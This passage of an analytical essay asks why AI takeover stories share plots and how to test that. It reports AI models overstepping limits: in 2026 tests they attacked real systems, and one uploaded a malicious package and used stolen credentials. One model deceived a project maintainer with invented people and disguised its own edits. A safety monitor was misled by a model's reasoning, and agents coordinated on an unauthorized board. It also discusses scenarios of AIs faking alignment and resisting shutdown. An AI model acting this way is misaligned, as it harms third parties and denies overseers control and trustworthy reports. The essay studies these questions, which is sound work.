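The best general argument for the familiar plot is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to seek power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains it by separating final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve its final goals. One AI might want to cure a disease and another to sell advertising. Both could use more computers and money, and neither will succeed if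 somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. So an AI can have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources even though nobody gave it either aim.

If this is right, many combinations become less plausible. A capable AI that plans far ahead and has the wrong goal should seldom leave resources alone or let people retrain it. That would explain why Clippy, Sable and U3 all collect computers. But ten rival AIs would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist retraining as one would, whether they developed over a weekend or over twenty years and wherever their goals came from. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't explain why writers prefer a single AI or a sudden jump in ability.

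Carlsmith thinks people often leave the argument too vague, including in some of his own earlier work. An AI may have some reason to seek power, but not enough to act on. He compares the AI to an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of success, and would then have to live under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, likes her present life and fears getting caught, and on how she feels about lying and stealing.

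Suppose her present life is worth 60 points to her, a successful theft is worth 90 after subtracting her guilt, and getting caught is worth 0. She should steal only if her chance of success is above two-thirds. If success were certain, she should steal even if the theft were worth only slightly more than 60.

The same applies to an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. It can ignore what would happen if it failed, and if it has scruples about one method, it can probably find another. Even a weak preference for more power may then be enough to make it try. Carlsmith suggests that the traditional argument for expecting a takeover grew out of this extreme case. Where many AIs are about equally strong and people are watching, an AI with the same goals might do better by obeying. So instrumental convergence supports the standard plot most strongly when we have already accepted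 the standard setting, in which one AI is far ahead of everyone else.

### Many routes, one ending

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the ending of their story but not the route to it. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they compare predicting the order of technical breakthroughs to predicting the weather a month ahead. They tried to show that Sable, the AI in the story, has many options and that the plot follows an arbitrary one.

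If 95 of 100 equally likely routes end in disaster and three authors each pick a route at random, there is an 86% chance that all three stories end in disaster, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three follow the same route. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim could therefore explain why the Sable story, Clymer's story and the race ending of *AI 2027* all end so badly. But the claim makes it more surprising that all three include an engineered disease and an agentic AI that picks up a hidden aim in training.

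Someone could reply that this route is much more likely than the others. If so, the choice isn't arbitrary, and the stories are partly forecasts. The alternative is that several authors chose it because it was the easiest to write, which is the selection explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that explanation without weakening their position, because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would close every route. But people who design tests for deceptive AI or screen orders for synthetic DNA need to know which routes are likely.

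The claim about the endpoint is also disputed. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asks how the arrival of human-level AI might go very badly. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump and takes place in believable institutions. But he considers both less likely than he once might have, because current models fail in a way he calls "bounded misalignment". They cheat on a task, or go to such lengths to complete it that they ignore common sense, but they don't generally pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing something unrelated.

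If things do go very badly, Barak guesses it will be a "hot mess", in which many causes add up and no single event is to blame. So a researcher at a leading AI company thinks the most likely kind of bad future is the one with the fewest stories about it. This is only weak evidence against the plausibility explanation, because the hot mess is a catch-all category, and people tend to give those high probabilities, as respondents did with "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey. It also covers disasters that wouldn't count as takeovers.

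### When a story won't come together

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses the difficulty of writing a story to test policies. If a policy's supporters can't write a plausible scenario in which it solves the hard problems, the team considers that "a big red flag". One proposal, for example, is to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done in earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI does all office work, people might move to manual jobs. The writer then has to ask how soon AI researchers will automate those jobs too, and the proposal begins to look inadequate.

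The team recommends asking at each step whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. Asking this can reveal a missing step that somebody could take. While drafting its next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause, then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. It added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology. The pause was still a possible outcome, even though it had been hard to write without that step.

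In AI Futures Project's test, a plausible story is a minimum requirement for a policy and doesn't show that the policy is good. The project also warns that writers can become more confident while remaining confused about parts they have glossed over, or cling to one scenario because they worked on it so long. The test has another weakness when we apply it to takeovers nobody has written about. If a writer struggles to make such a story plausible, the cause may be the writer's own limitations rather than a flaw in the scenario.

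A story's being hard to write suggests that the scenario is improbable when the writer can name somebody who would stop the takeover but can't explain why they would fail. Gradual disempowerment drew this objection, on the grounds that honest AIs would warn the people in charge. The difficulty is much weaker evidence when every step is believable but the story is tedious, as with thousands of companies letting software choose their suppliers. One way to tell the difference is to summarize the plot on a single page, which removes the tedium but leaves any hole in the plot.

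Missing knowledge is harder to recognize. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine describing today's world to somebody in 1925, when most people had never listened to a radio, driven a car or seen a refrigerator. Explaining social media, or obesity as a major problem, would require changing the listener's whole picture of the world. A 1925 writer's failure to imagine such a future would not have been evidence about how likely it was. Stories can also go unwritten for lack of effort. The *AI 2027* team abandoned one treaty story as unrealistic and later spent a year writing another, *AI 2040*.

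The end of the Soviet Union shows that even a well-informed writer can predict an outcome correctly but be wrong about how it will happen. In his 1970 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the country would collapse and its non-Russian peoples would break away, but he thought a war with China would cause this. Instead, in December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge and declared that the union no longer existed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who commanded tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, resigned later that month.

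A writer in 1985 who asked whether everyone was following their interests would probably have shown the party, the army and the secret police fighting to keep the Soviet Union together. Some of their leaders tried a coup in August 1991, but it failed within three days. People died in Lithuania and the Caucasus during the breakup, but it was far more peaceful than the one Amalrik predicted. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised a related objection, that the equilibrium question assumes leaders don't act on ego or whim, when sometimes they do.

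We can't infer from one surprise how often hard-to-write stories come true, because nobody keeps a list of the improbable stories that didn't. But the Soviet case shows that "I can't see why they would let this happen" is weak evidence when it rests on a guess about how powerful people will behave, and better evidence when it rests on physics or arithmetic.

### What some AIs did in 2026

Recent incidents give limited evidence about which combinations occur outside stories. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target. All four prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

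In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, where most programmers get Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model first concluded that it was inside a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realized its mistake, though in most reruns it kept going.

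In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called the behavior reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

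This is far from the usual plot, in which AIs like Sable and Agent-4 hide their own aims. Yet Mythos 5 could mislead its overseers without trying to. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. So a story could include the heist and the late discovery without giving the AI a secret plan.

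In other tests, the same model behaved more like a character in a thriller. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 test runs in July 2026 in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of them, AIs took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. While trying to slip malicious code into a public software project, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

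So the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases doesn't hold across two sets of tests, even for the same model. AISI's case isn't a hidden plan for power either, because the deception served the task and AISI can't yet say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

None of these incidents was a takeover, and all happened in tests that asked AIs, with some of their usual safeguards off, to attack computers. They are also only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose reckless AIs and secretly scheming ones cause trouble equally often, but investigators catch 90% of the reckless cases and 10% of the scheming ones. Nine out of ten known cases will then be reckless, and there is about a 66% chance that four known cases would include no scheming. The four incidents are therefore very weak evidence against hidden schemers, especially as all four came from tests built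 by the same outside partner. They do show that capable AIs can do serious unauthorized things in a way that few takeover stories describe.

### Three takeovers nobody has worked out

**An openly misaligned AI that people keep using.** Everyone knows that the AI often does things it shouldn't, but they rely on it more each year anyway. The obvious objection is that people would switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument, because it assumes that people will have several chances to intervene. They reply that a superintelligence would prepare for a shutdown, for example by making copies of itself. They also note that no leading laboratory paused when a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month delay.

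This scenario only needs an AI that earns its users more than its misbehavior costs them, not one clever enough to prevent a shutdown. In its September assessment, Anthropic also reported that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the PyPI case, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has released both newer models, with safeguards that the test left out. A mild version of the scenario is therefore already ordinary commercial practice.

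The historical evidence is mixed on whether people would tolerate a worse version. Countries went on burning coal and oil for decades after scientists warned about the climate, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People seem to tolerate harm more easily when it is slow and falls on somebody else. Barak gives a reason to doubt that mild misalignment would stay mild once AI helps to build its successors. After 20 generations, misalignment that grew by 10% each time would be almost seven times as large, while misalignment that shrank by 10% each time would fall to about an eighth of its original level. It is unlikely to hold steady, but a story could take place while it is growing. An AI with a long-term plan would have reason to hide its misalignment, so the story would need an AI with bad habits rather than a schemer. With that restriction, the combination is unexplored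 rather than implausible. *AI 2027* comes close when the committee keeps using Agent-4, but the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is still in dispute at that point.

A fast catastrophe with no plotter is a coherent idea. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Similar interactions between military systems could kill a great many people in an afternoon. But a takeover also requires AI systems to be making the most important decisions afterwards, and a sudden disaster is more likely to cause destruction than to put them in that position. Control could pass to them through ordinary delegation, but that would be slower, because companies have to sign contracts and governments have to change laws.

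Many AIs can act together quickly without a mastermind. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the AI company over six days in July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while trying to get past a hacking test. But each agent was planning, so the incident still involved plotting. A fast takeover by many AIs without any plotting is unlikely. It is more likely if people have already handed over most of the economy and the fast event only completes the process. Yudkowsky and Soares sketched a gradual opening roughly like this but didn't use it. In it, people patch each problem until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they try.

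**A takeover by a mostly benevolent AI.** A takeover, as defined here, requires an AI with some goals that people wouldn't endorse, which rules out a wholly benevolent AI but not a mostly benevolent one. Carlsmith mentions an AI that learns to be harmless and interprets this as minimizing harm even in the distant future, which its developers never intended. Such an AI might want people to be healthy and safe but refuse to let them make a dangerous decision. If it could take over easily, its dislike of violence wouldn't stop it, but would lead it to choose a gentler method.

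Barak objects to this outcome because he thinks AI should "serve humanity, not lead it". He would not want an AI to leak classified documents even to expose an abuse of power, and he doesn't consider a future under AI control good even if everyone is well off. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably call the scenario unlikely, since they think hopeful stories make AI far too easy to align. If they are right, an AI that gets most human values right will be rare. But if current training methods come close to succeeding, such an AI could be one of the likelier ways for people to lose control. Nobody knows which is true, so the lack of detailed scenarios isn't a sign that writers have examined this future and found it impossible. They have explored it in fiction, though not as a forecast. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to protect people from harm forbid one risky activity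 after another until people have almost nothing left to do.

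## How could one test whether the clustering reflects plausibility or selection?

Arguments about single plots, such as a takeover by a kindly but overprotective AI, are a limited test because careful readers disagree about whether a given plot is believable. A stronger test would compare how often people write about each of many kinds of takeover with how likely each kind is.

### A model with two factors

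Suppose again that a combination's share of the stories is proportional to its probability times how easy it is to write. One can measure ease of writing as the chance that a writer who considers the combination goes on to write it. If that chance is the same for every combination, the stories are a fair sample of the possible takeovers, and plausibility explains the clustering. If it varies widely, selection explains at least part of the clustering.

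In an invented example, 24 of 40 stories feature a secretive lone AI and four feature a structural loss of control. Experts think that a takeover, if it came, would have a 30% chance of being the first kind and a 25% chance of being the second. The lone AI's share of the stories is twice its probability (60% against 30%), while the structural scenario's share is 0.4 times its probability (10% against 25%). If writers consider each plot in proportion to its probability, they are five times as likely to write a lone-AI plot they consider as a structural one (2 divided by 0.4). The lone AI has six times as many stories, and its higher probability accounts for a factor of only 1.2.

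The fivefold figure is rough because there are so few structural stories. Even if all 40 authors had worked independently, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7 to 20. Authors borrow from one another, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

The expert ratings are a bigger problem, because many experts on AI risk have read the same stories, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Suppose that experts who had never read the stories would have given the lone AI 20% and the structural scenario 30%. The ratios would then be 3 and one-third, a ninefold difference instead of a fivefold one. Ratings influenced by the stories would therefore hide part of the bias we want to measure. If the experts just repeated the proportions they had seen in print, the results would show no bias. Experts who are tired of hearing about *The Terminator* might instead rate the lone AI too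 low, which would exaggerate the bias.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a review of ways to study the subject, Avin (2024) gives a similar warning about expert surveys in general. The estimates could all be wrong in the same way, so a survey is better evidence of what experts believe now than of what will happen.

The model also assumes that writers divide their effort among scenarios in proportion to probability. A sensible forecaster may not do this, since someone with time for one story will often choose the likeliest scenario. If 40 forecasters all gave the lone AI a 30% chance and every other scenario slightly less, all 40 might write about the lone AI, even if none of them preferred dramatic plots. Researchers couldn't distinguish this from a preference for drama by counting stories, so they would also have to ask writers how they chose.

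### What a full study would need

Researchers would first need a list of texts that doesn't depend on their memory. They could search forums, journals, think tank websites and publishers' catalogs for every English text since 2014 that describes a takeover step by step in at least 1,000 words. They would then draw a random sample, with forecasts and novels in separate groups and no more than one text from each team of authors. Ideally, they would count the sample twice, once with all texts weighted equally and once weighted by readership, since the most popular narratives seem less varied than the rest.

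The researchers would publish their list of features before reading the sample. Otherwise they could make almost any collection look clustered, or scattered, by picking the right features afterwards.

Two people would then code each story independently. The percentage of stories on which they agree can be misleading, because coders often agree by chance when a feature is very common. If each coder picked 95% of the stories at random and marked them as having an agentic AI, the two would still agree about 90% of the time, so 90% agreement would be no better than chance. If each marked 60% of the stories as having a lone AI, they would agree by chance only 52% of the time, so 90% agreement would be much better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. With 90% agreement, it would be about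 0 for the first feature and 0.79 for the second.

The hardest step is to get probability ratings from people who haven't read the stories, because people who know nothing about AI takeover usually don't know much about AI either. Researchers could recruit economists, military planners and insurers, give them neutral lists of features instead of plots, and ask which films and scenarios they already knew. They could also have a random half of the raters read a takeover story first. The difference between the two halves' average ratings would show how far one story moves a rating, and so roughly how much to correct the ratings of people who have read dozens.

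Authors could supply the most direct evidence by listing every plot they had considered, rating each one's probability and explaining why they did or didn't write it. Yudkowsky and Soares have already publicly described three openings they didn't use, and the *AI 2027* team has described a treaty ending it gave up on. But authors may not remember plots they rejected within seconds, and they can't report plots that never occurred to them.

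The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | If plausibility explains the clustering | If selection explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories per kind of takeover, against ratings from people who haven't read them | The two roughly match | Familiar plots have many more stories than their ratings would predict |
| Authors' reasons for dropping a plot | A step didn't work | The plot was dull, long or hard to explain |
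| Stories for specialists and stories for the public | Much the same mix | More villains and decisive endings in stories for the public |
| Stories that writers produce on request about sparse regions | Judges find holes in them | Judges find them about as believable as the usual ones |

No published study appears to have combined these measurements. Clarke and Martin coded seven scenarios but did not sample them at random. The 2020 survey collected probability ratings, but from researchers who had probably read many of the stories.

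### Starting from a list of features

Another approach is to generate scenarios without starting from a plot and see whether the familiar ones come back. In *general morphological analysis*, developed by the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, analysts list the main dimensions of a problem and a few possible conditions for each. They then rule out pairs of conditions that can't occur together, along with every combination that contains such a pair. The remaining combinations are possible scenarios, including some that nobody would have thought of as a story.

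*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a version of this method to AI. It uses 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed and how widely advanced AI spreads, with three or four conditions each, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. A single judgment that two conditions can't occur together, if each comes from a dimension with three conditions, removes a ninth of all the combinations, or almost 1.7 million.

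They also surveyed experts and received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for its impact on stability and security. These are some of the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Moderate takeoff | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Centralized: a small group or one system has advanced AI | 0.38 | 0.75 |
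| Multipolar | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Decentralized: advanced AI is widely accessible | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The respondents thought a fast takeoff and centralized AI were less likely than the middle options but more dangerous. The best-known takeover stories combine these two conditions, so writers may be choosing what would be worst rather than what is most likely or most dramatic. This would still be selection, but it would be defensible, because a warning about the worst case can be useful even if that case is improbable.

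The scores can't go straight into the two-factor model. Respondents rated each condition separately on a verbal scale, so the likelihoods for centralized, multipolar and decentralized AI add up to 1.53 instead of 1. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias, and they recruited partly through AI alignment forums and existential risk conferences, where people would have known the usual stories. The survey also ended before ChatGPT came out.

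Their method is also weak as a test of which features belong together, because they scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two individual scores. A fast takeoff with multipolar AI would get a likelihood of about 0.56, more than the 0.45 for a fast takeoff alone, which is the conjunction fallacy. The respondents never said whether the two conditions fit together, which is what we most want to know.

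An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues turned the groups into scenarios. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed several scenario methods, lists four scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". It points out that they describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they can be only as reliable as the forecasts. Respondents expected many AIs, which departs from the familiar plot, but the results also showed increased concern about systems that seek influence, which are close to the kind of AI in that plot.

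### How planners cut the list

Planners can't use 15 million scenarios, so they have to narrow the set. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law that had only 486 combinations of features. Even that was too many, so the study assessed the features mostly one at a time. This avoids choosing a plot but misses how features interact. For example, if powerful AI arrives early, that might be good if alignment is easy and terrible if alignment is hard.

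The British government recorded how it chose its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts identified five major uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed 19 that they considered implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13, which eliminated eight scenarios that had been judged plausible. Few projects show the effects of both plausibility and selection so clearly, although the experts who judged plausibility might have shared blind spots.

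The Government Office for Science's updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), has six uncertainties: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Each now has a scale from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and there are again five scenarios. One of them, a boom in which people keep control of most tasks, has entirely new themes and was included partly to balance risks with opportunities. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is.

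Only one of the scenarios, "Take-Off", has AI systems with concealed goals. The AIs picked up these goals by accident in training, have significant control over critical systems, and can coordinate with one another. The United States leads, China is close behind, and both neglect safety to race. Apart from the number of AIs, this takeover story could be a summary of *AI 2027*, even though the method that produced it began with 32 neutral combinations.

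"Transformation Economy" comes closer to a sparse region. AI is generally safe and does what people ask, but competition pushes people out of most decisions and many of them out of work, while the profits go mostly abroad. These are the first steps of a structural loss of control, but the scenario treats them as an economic problem and stops in 2030, with only a brief outlook to 2040. The Government Office for Science also warns that dependence on AI could do serious harm even without dramatic progress, but that warning didn't become a takeover scenario.

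CFG used a similar method. It started with 25 features and kept nine that it considered important and reasonably independent of one another. It left out job losses, because they depend on other features, and a jump to superintelligence within a month. Each of the nine features has a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

CFG describes four rules for discarding combinations, which together leave 210 of the 512. One rule discards futures in which nobody has a reliable way to align AI and AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research. CFG's reasoning is that AI would be less capable and agentic in such a future, making alignment less critical. This is sensible, but the rule removes a quarter of the combinations, and with them any takeover by mediocre AIs that spread through the economy without ever improving themselves.

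Another rule removed futures in which powerful AI is freely downloadable and nobody misuses it on a large scale. CFG says it deliberately excluded this outcome "not because it is unlikely", but because planners have more use for scenarios with misuse. Its staff then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which eventually became the five published scenarios.

One of the ten endings in CFG's *The future of AI*, "Loss of control", is an outright takeover. The world's AIs have different goals, and most have only pretended to share human goals. Because open conflict might destroy them all, they negotiate in secret and agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. In early 2032, bird-sized drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. Some of the AIs care about people, so the successor sets aside safe zones that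 are together the size of North America. People live there in comfort, but by 2196 only 220 million are left.

The clashing goals and surviving humans are unusual, but the pretense, sudden strike and joint successor are not. Rival AIs also build a joint successor in *AI 2027*. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, because CFG exchanged feedback with that project and consulted two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

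The same scenario's more hopeful ending may be the more original. In it, AIs run an economy too complex for people to understand. They keep everyone healthy and prosperous and regularly ask for people's views, but they no longer act only in human interests. Many have come to love hard mathematical problems, for example, and sometimes use resources that people want for something else. This is close to the takeover by mostly benevolent AIs that hardly anyone has developed at length, and CFG presents it as the good outcome.

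### Playing the future instead of writing it

In a role-play, no single author controls the plot. The best-documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of exercises that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the early version. Players chose their own roles, from presidents to activists, and took whatever actions they liked. A facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers, and each turn covered a year or two.

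One rule of thumb for avoiding the obvious is that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. Players who follow it include unlikely events about as often as they should occur, which a single most-likely storyline can't do.

The free-form games covered subjects that takeover stories rarely mention, including religion, new social movements and the environment. One ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, and a newly developed human-level AI whose estimated chance of being safe ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the source. Novelists avoid endings this muddled, but a game can end this way because the players run out of time, whether or not the plot has concluded.

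To find patterns, the designers made the game more structured. In the later version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team takes two policy actions and divides its researchers among projects, openly or in secret. The goal is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

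Several teams often reached the goal on the same final turn, a pattern described as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Each of these teams rolls dice to find out whether its AI is safe, and one unsafe AI is enough to cause a bad ending. If each AI had a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that all were safe would be 49% with two AIs and 24% with four. No team delayed its AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

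These games therefore covered a kind of scenario that the best-known narratives neglect, in which several powerful AIs arrive together. We learn much less from them about the AIs themselves, because no team plays an AI and dice determine whether the AI is safe. The game therefore can't show whether a real one would scheme, wait or obey. The races also result partly from the rules, since the designers set out to simulate a race. In early experiments, the designers included players who could neither develop AI nor regulate it directly, but dropped them because they had little effect. A structural scenario needs such people, because it is about workers, customers and voters gradually losing their influence.

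Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other biases. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they say they steered its narratives, both openly and unintentionally. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI risk, and ran five of the games at effective altruism conferences, so the players could easily have brought the familiar stories with them.

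There is some evidence that role-play improves predictions. In studies that Avin and colleagues cite, people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people, including experts, who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. But every side in those conflicts was human, so the results are better evidence of how a government might react to AI than of what the AI would do.

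### Collecting stories and putting numbers on them

AI Impacts wanted its vignettes to reduce bias, but it planned to start from drafts written with "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios". Writers would ask for comments on realism and revise until the criticism died down. This process removes mistakes, but it may also remove whatever reviewers find strange, which could make an unusual story more like the usual one. The project held two small workshops. Without a rule for choosing scenarios, its collection can show that a particular future has a coherent story, but we can learn very little from a gap in the collection.

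A later scenario forecasting workshop combined stories with probabilities. Each participant wrote a five-stage path from the present to superintelligence, then discussed it in a group of three. The groups asked, for example, when they would expect superintelligence if events followed the scenario as far as stage three, and how likely a good future or people losing power would then be. These questions separate how likely the early steps are from what would follow if they happened. But participants chose their own plots, and only six agreed to share their scenarios, so the sample is too small and too self-selected to show which kinds of scenario people neglect.

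Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent institution for this purpose. One group would invent detailed AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would repeat. They base the idea on a US government program that makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. One exercise specified a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, its location at a street corner in Atlanta, and the speed and direction of the wind.

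Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Insurers usually learn from the last group, which doesn't help with unprecedented AI disasters. Each new scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, where someone can estimate its risk. In their simplest model, the total loss is the sum of the losses from events that arrive at random. A disaster that happens once a century on average and costs $50 billion would add $500 million a year to the expected loss. Estimating the risk might calm people as well as alarm them, because a frightening story could turn out to be very unlikely.

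The proposal would keep the storytellers and the underwriters independent, so nobody would both choose a plot and rate it. The two-factor model requires this separation. But the underwriters would still read detailed narratives, and vivid detail can raise their estimates. Giving half of them only a bare list of features would show how much the storytelling had added to the other half's estimates.

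Structural scenarios might also fare badly in such a system. An underwriter can price a bomb on a street corner more easily than a slow loss of influence, which has no specific date and may cause no financial loss. Stix and colleagues ran into this problem and left gradual disempowerment out of their damage estimates. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial with real underwriters.

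### Assigning plots at random

An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly than any of these methods. Researchers would list story features, combine them in every way that isn't logically contradictory, and assign the combinations to writers at random. One writer might get a narrow AI, many owners and a partial recovery, while another might get a general AI that escapes and kills everyone. Since nobody could choose a plot, the usual reasons for choosing one would no longer affect which stories get written.

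Each combination would need several writers, so that one bad writer couldn't ruin its result. The group should include forecasters, novelists and people who know how ministries or armies work, all with the same deadline and word limit. Language models could produce many more stories, but these tend to resemble one another, so the models couldn't replace the human writers. Writers who gave up would have to explain where they got stuck. It would also be evidence if half of those with sparse combinations gave up and hardly any of the others did.

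An editor would even out the style, and judges who knew nothing about the assignments would read the results. They would answer three separate questions: how much they enjoyed the story, which step was the weakest, and how likely that step was to happen as described. The answers could reveal more than which explanation is right:

- If judges find serious holes in the stories about sparse combinations, writers have probably avoided those combinations for good reason.
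- If judges find these stories just as believable but less enjoyable, the needs of storytelling are the likelier cause.
- If judges find them just as believable and just as enjoyable, writers have probably never thought of them, or have been copying one another.

Eighty stories might be enough for a first attempt, with 40 about common combinations and 40 about sparse ones. If believability scores on a 10-point scale typically vary by about two points from story to story, a gap of less than about 0.9 points between the group averages could easily be due to chance. A larger gap would be worth taking seriously.

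The judges could still find a story believable just because it is familiar, for example if they have seen many films about escaping AIs. One remedy is to split the stories into steps and send each step to a specialist who never sees the rest. A procurement officer could judge whether a ministry would buy the software, and a general whether an army would hand over targeting, without knowing that the story ends in a takeover.

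This would work better for steps that depend on people than for steps that depend on a future AI, which nobody has experience with. It also wouldn't produce a trustworthy probability for a whole story, because small errors in the estimate for each step multiply. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the steps before it, all ten happen 35% of the time, but at 80% that falls to 11%. Comparing common and sparse combinations is safer, since the same errors should affect both.

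No one appears to have run such an experiment. Martin and Clarke's sequel comes closest, but they picked the combinations themselves and had no blind judges. Their four sketches would make good first assignments for other writers.
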